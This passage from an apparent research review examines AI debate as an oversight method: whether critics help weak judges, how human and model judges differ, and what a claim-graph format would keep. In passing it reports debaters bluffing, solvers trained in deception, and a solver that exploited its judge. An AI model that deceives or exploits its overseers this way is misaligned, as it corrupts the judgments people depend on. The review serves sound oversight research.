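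The problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding an ordinary critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate than relying on the judge's opinion alone. Selecting the most persuasive criticisms made almost no further difference. On programming and puzzles, debate also helped more than giving the solver a similar amount of extra text for private reasoning, so the gain didn't come from length alone. On proofs, the extra reasoning worked better than debate.

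Judges benefited from having a critic, but selecting the critic to win hardly helped them further. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that persuasive skill is worth keeping for its own sake. But the main analysis covered only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small benefit from selection. Critics might also need more skill against solvers with stronger training in deception.

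*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests what judges need from a critic instead. In its experiments on programming and visual puzzles, the critic was free to agree with the solution, and nobody trained it to persuade. The study measured verdicts by averaging the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. It also examined whether judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves:

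| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

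A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage over the unaided judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of testing them. These two problems occurred together, so the study can't show which mattered more.

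In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the dividing line as a minimum level of capability in the judge. That capability can't simply be the ability to solve the problem alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the visual puzzles by itself and still benefited from the critic.

The critic's first speech produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. A graph could easily represent that speech if the speech stated a specific flaw the judge could test, such as "the program fails when the list is empty" rather than "the solution is unreliable." But a graph can't make a judge run the test, and a judge that repeats a critic's prose claims may accept the critic's nodes just as passively.

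### People and models reading the same kind of debate

People may need different things from a debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in speeches of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but the change was not significant.

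The gain is less impressive than it looks. Although the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic, the debate group happened to start well below 50 percent, so even random changes of mind would have moved it toward 50.

The model judges differed widely. When the researchers assigned them no beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, which was not quite statistically significant. The debaters were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the judges, and a claim graph that helps one judge could fail with another.

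Debate has also helped people who hold strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. GPT-4o argued each side and cited sources. People were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60.0 percent after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics, though the skeptics' gain was not statistically significant.

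Much of the benefit came from protecting correct beliefs. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Neither study optimized its debaters for persuasion, so people can benefit from debate without especially persuasive debaters. Neither study compared debates with and without evidence, or plain speeches with polished ones.

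### What a graph would keep or lose

The studies differ in how well they can separate evidence, explanation and style:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the comparison separates |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Persuasiveness, and whether debaters could quote, argue or both | Evidence from prose, but not explanation from style |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training, and whether each side could see the other's case | Evidence from refutation, but not explanation from style |
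| Carro and colleagues | Whether models argued for their own view | Apparent quality from winning, but with no measure of truth |
| Kenton and colleagues | Presence of a critic, word limits and rebuttals | The effect of criticism, but not which part of it worked |
| Arcadia Alignment | How strongly selection favored winning criticisms | Criticism from persuasive skill |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Which models served as critic and judge | A useful critic from a useless one, without varying style |
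| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Human or model judge | None of the three |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser or two | Two-sided from one-sided argument, but none of the three |

If better evidence explains the gains, a claim graph would keep nearly all of them, as long as its nodes included their sources and the honest debater had enough space. It might even work better than prose, as quotations alone did for Khan and colleagues' model judge. A graph of paraphrased claims without sources would lose this benefit, because the judge would have to rely on the debaters for what the story said.

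Stronger style is the least likely explanation for the gains, because style makes judges more accurate only if it favors the truth, and none of these studies shows that it does. The critics in Google DeepMind's experiment used emphasis and bluffing against both correct and incorrect solutions. If style does explain the gains, using a claim graph would remove them.

Clearer explanation is the hardest case. A graph keeps the extra steps in an explanation, since each can become a node, but it tends to lose examples, comparisons and simpler restatements. An honest debater might tell the judge to imagine pouring the melted ice back into the hole it left in the water. That sentence adds no evidence, and an extractor could delete it along with the silver pearl, but the judge might not understand the argument without it. None of these experiments kept the claims fixed while varying how clearly they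 were explained, so they don't show how much such sentences help.

One of Kenton and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that convincing a judge of the truth takes skill beyond identifying it. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly and another for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The first critic learned its task reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. An honest debater who knows the answer may therefore still need whatever explanatory tools the format allows.

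Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing a graph. Without a critic, the solver wrote its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. The solver reached a lower peak accuracy than it did with ordinary prose, and later exploited the judge more severely. They suspect that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics. If so, it would be safer to let debaters reason and write freely and have a separate extractor build the graph afterward.
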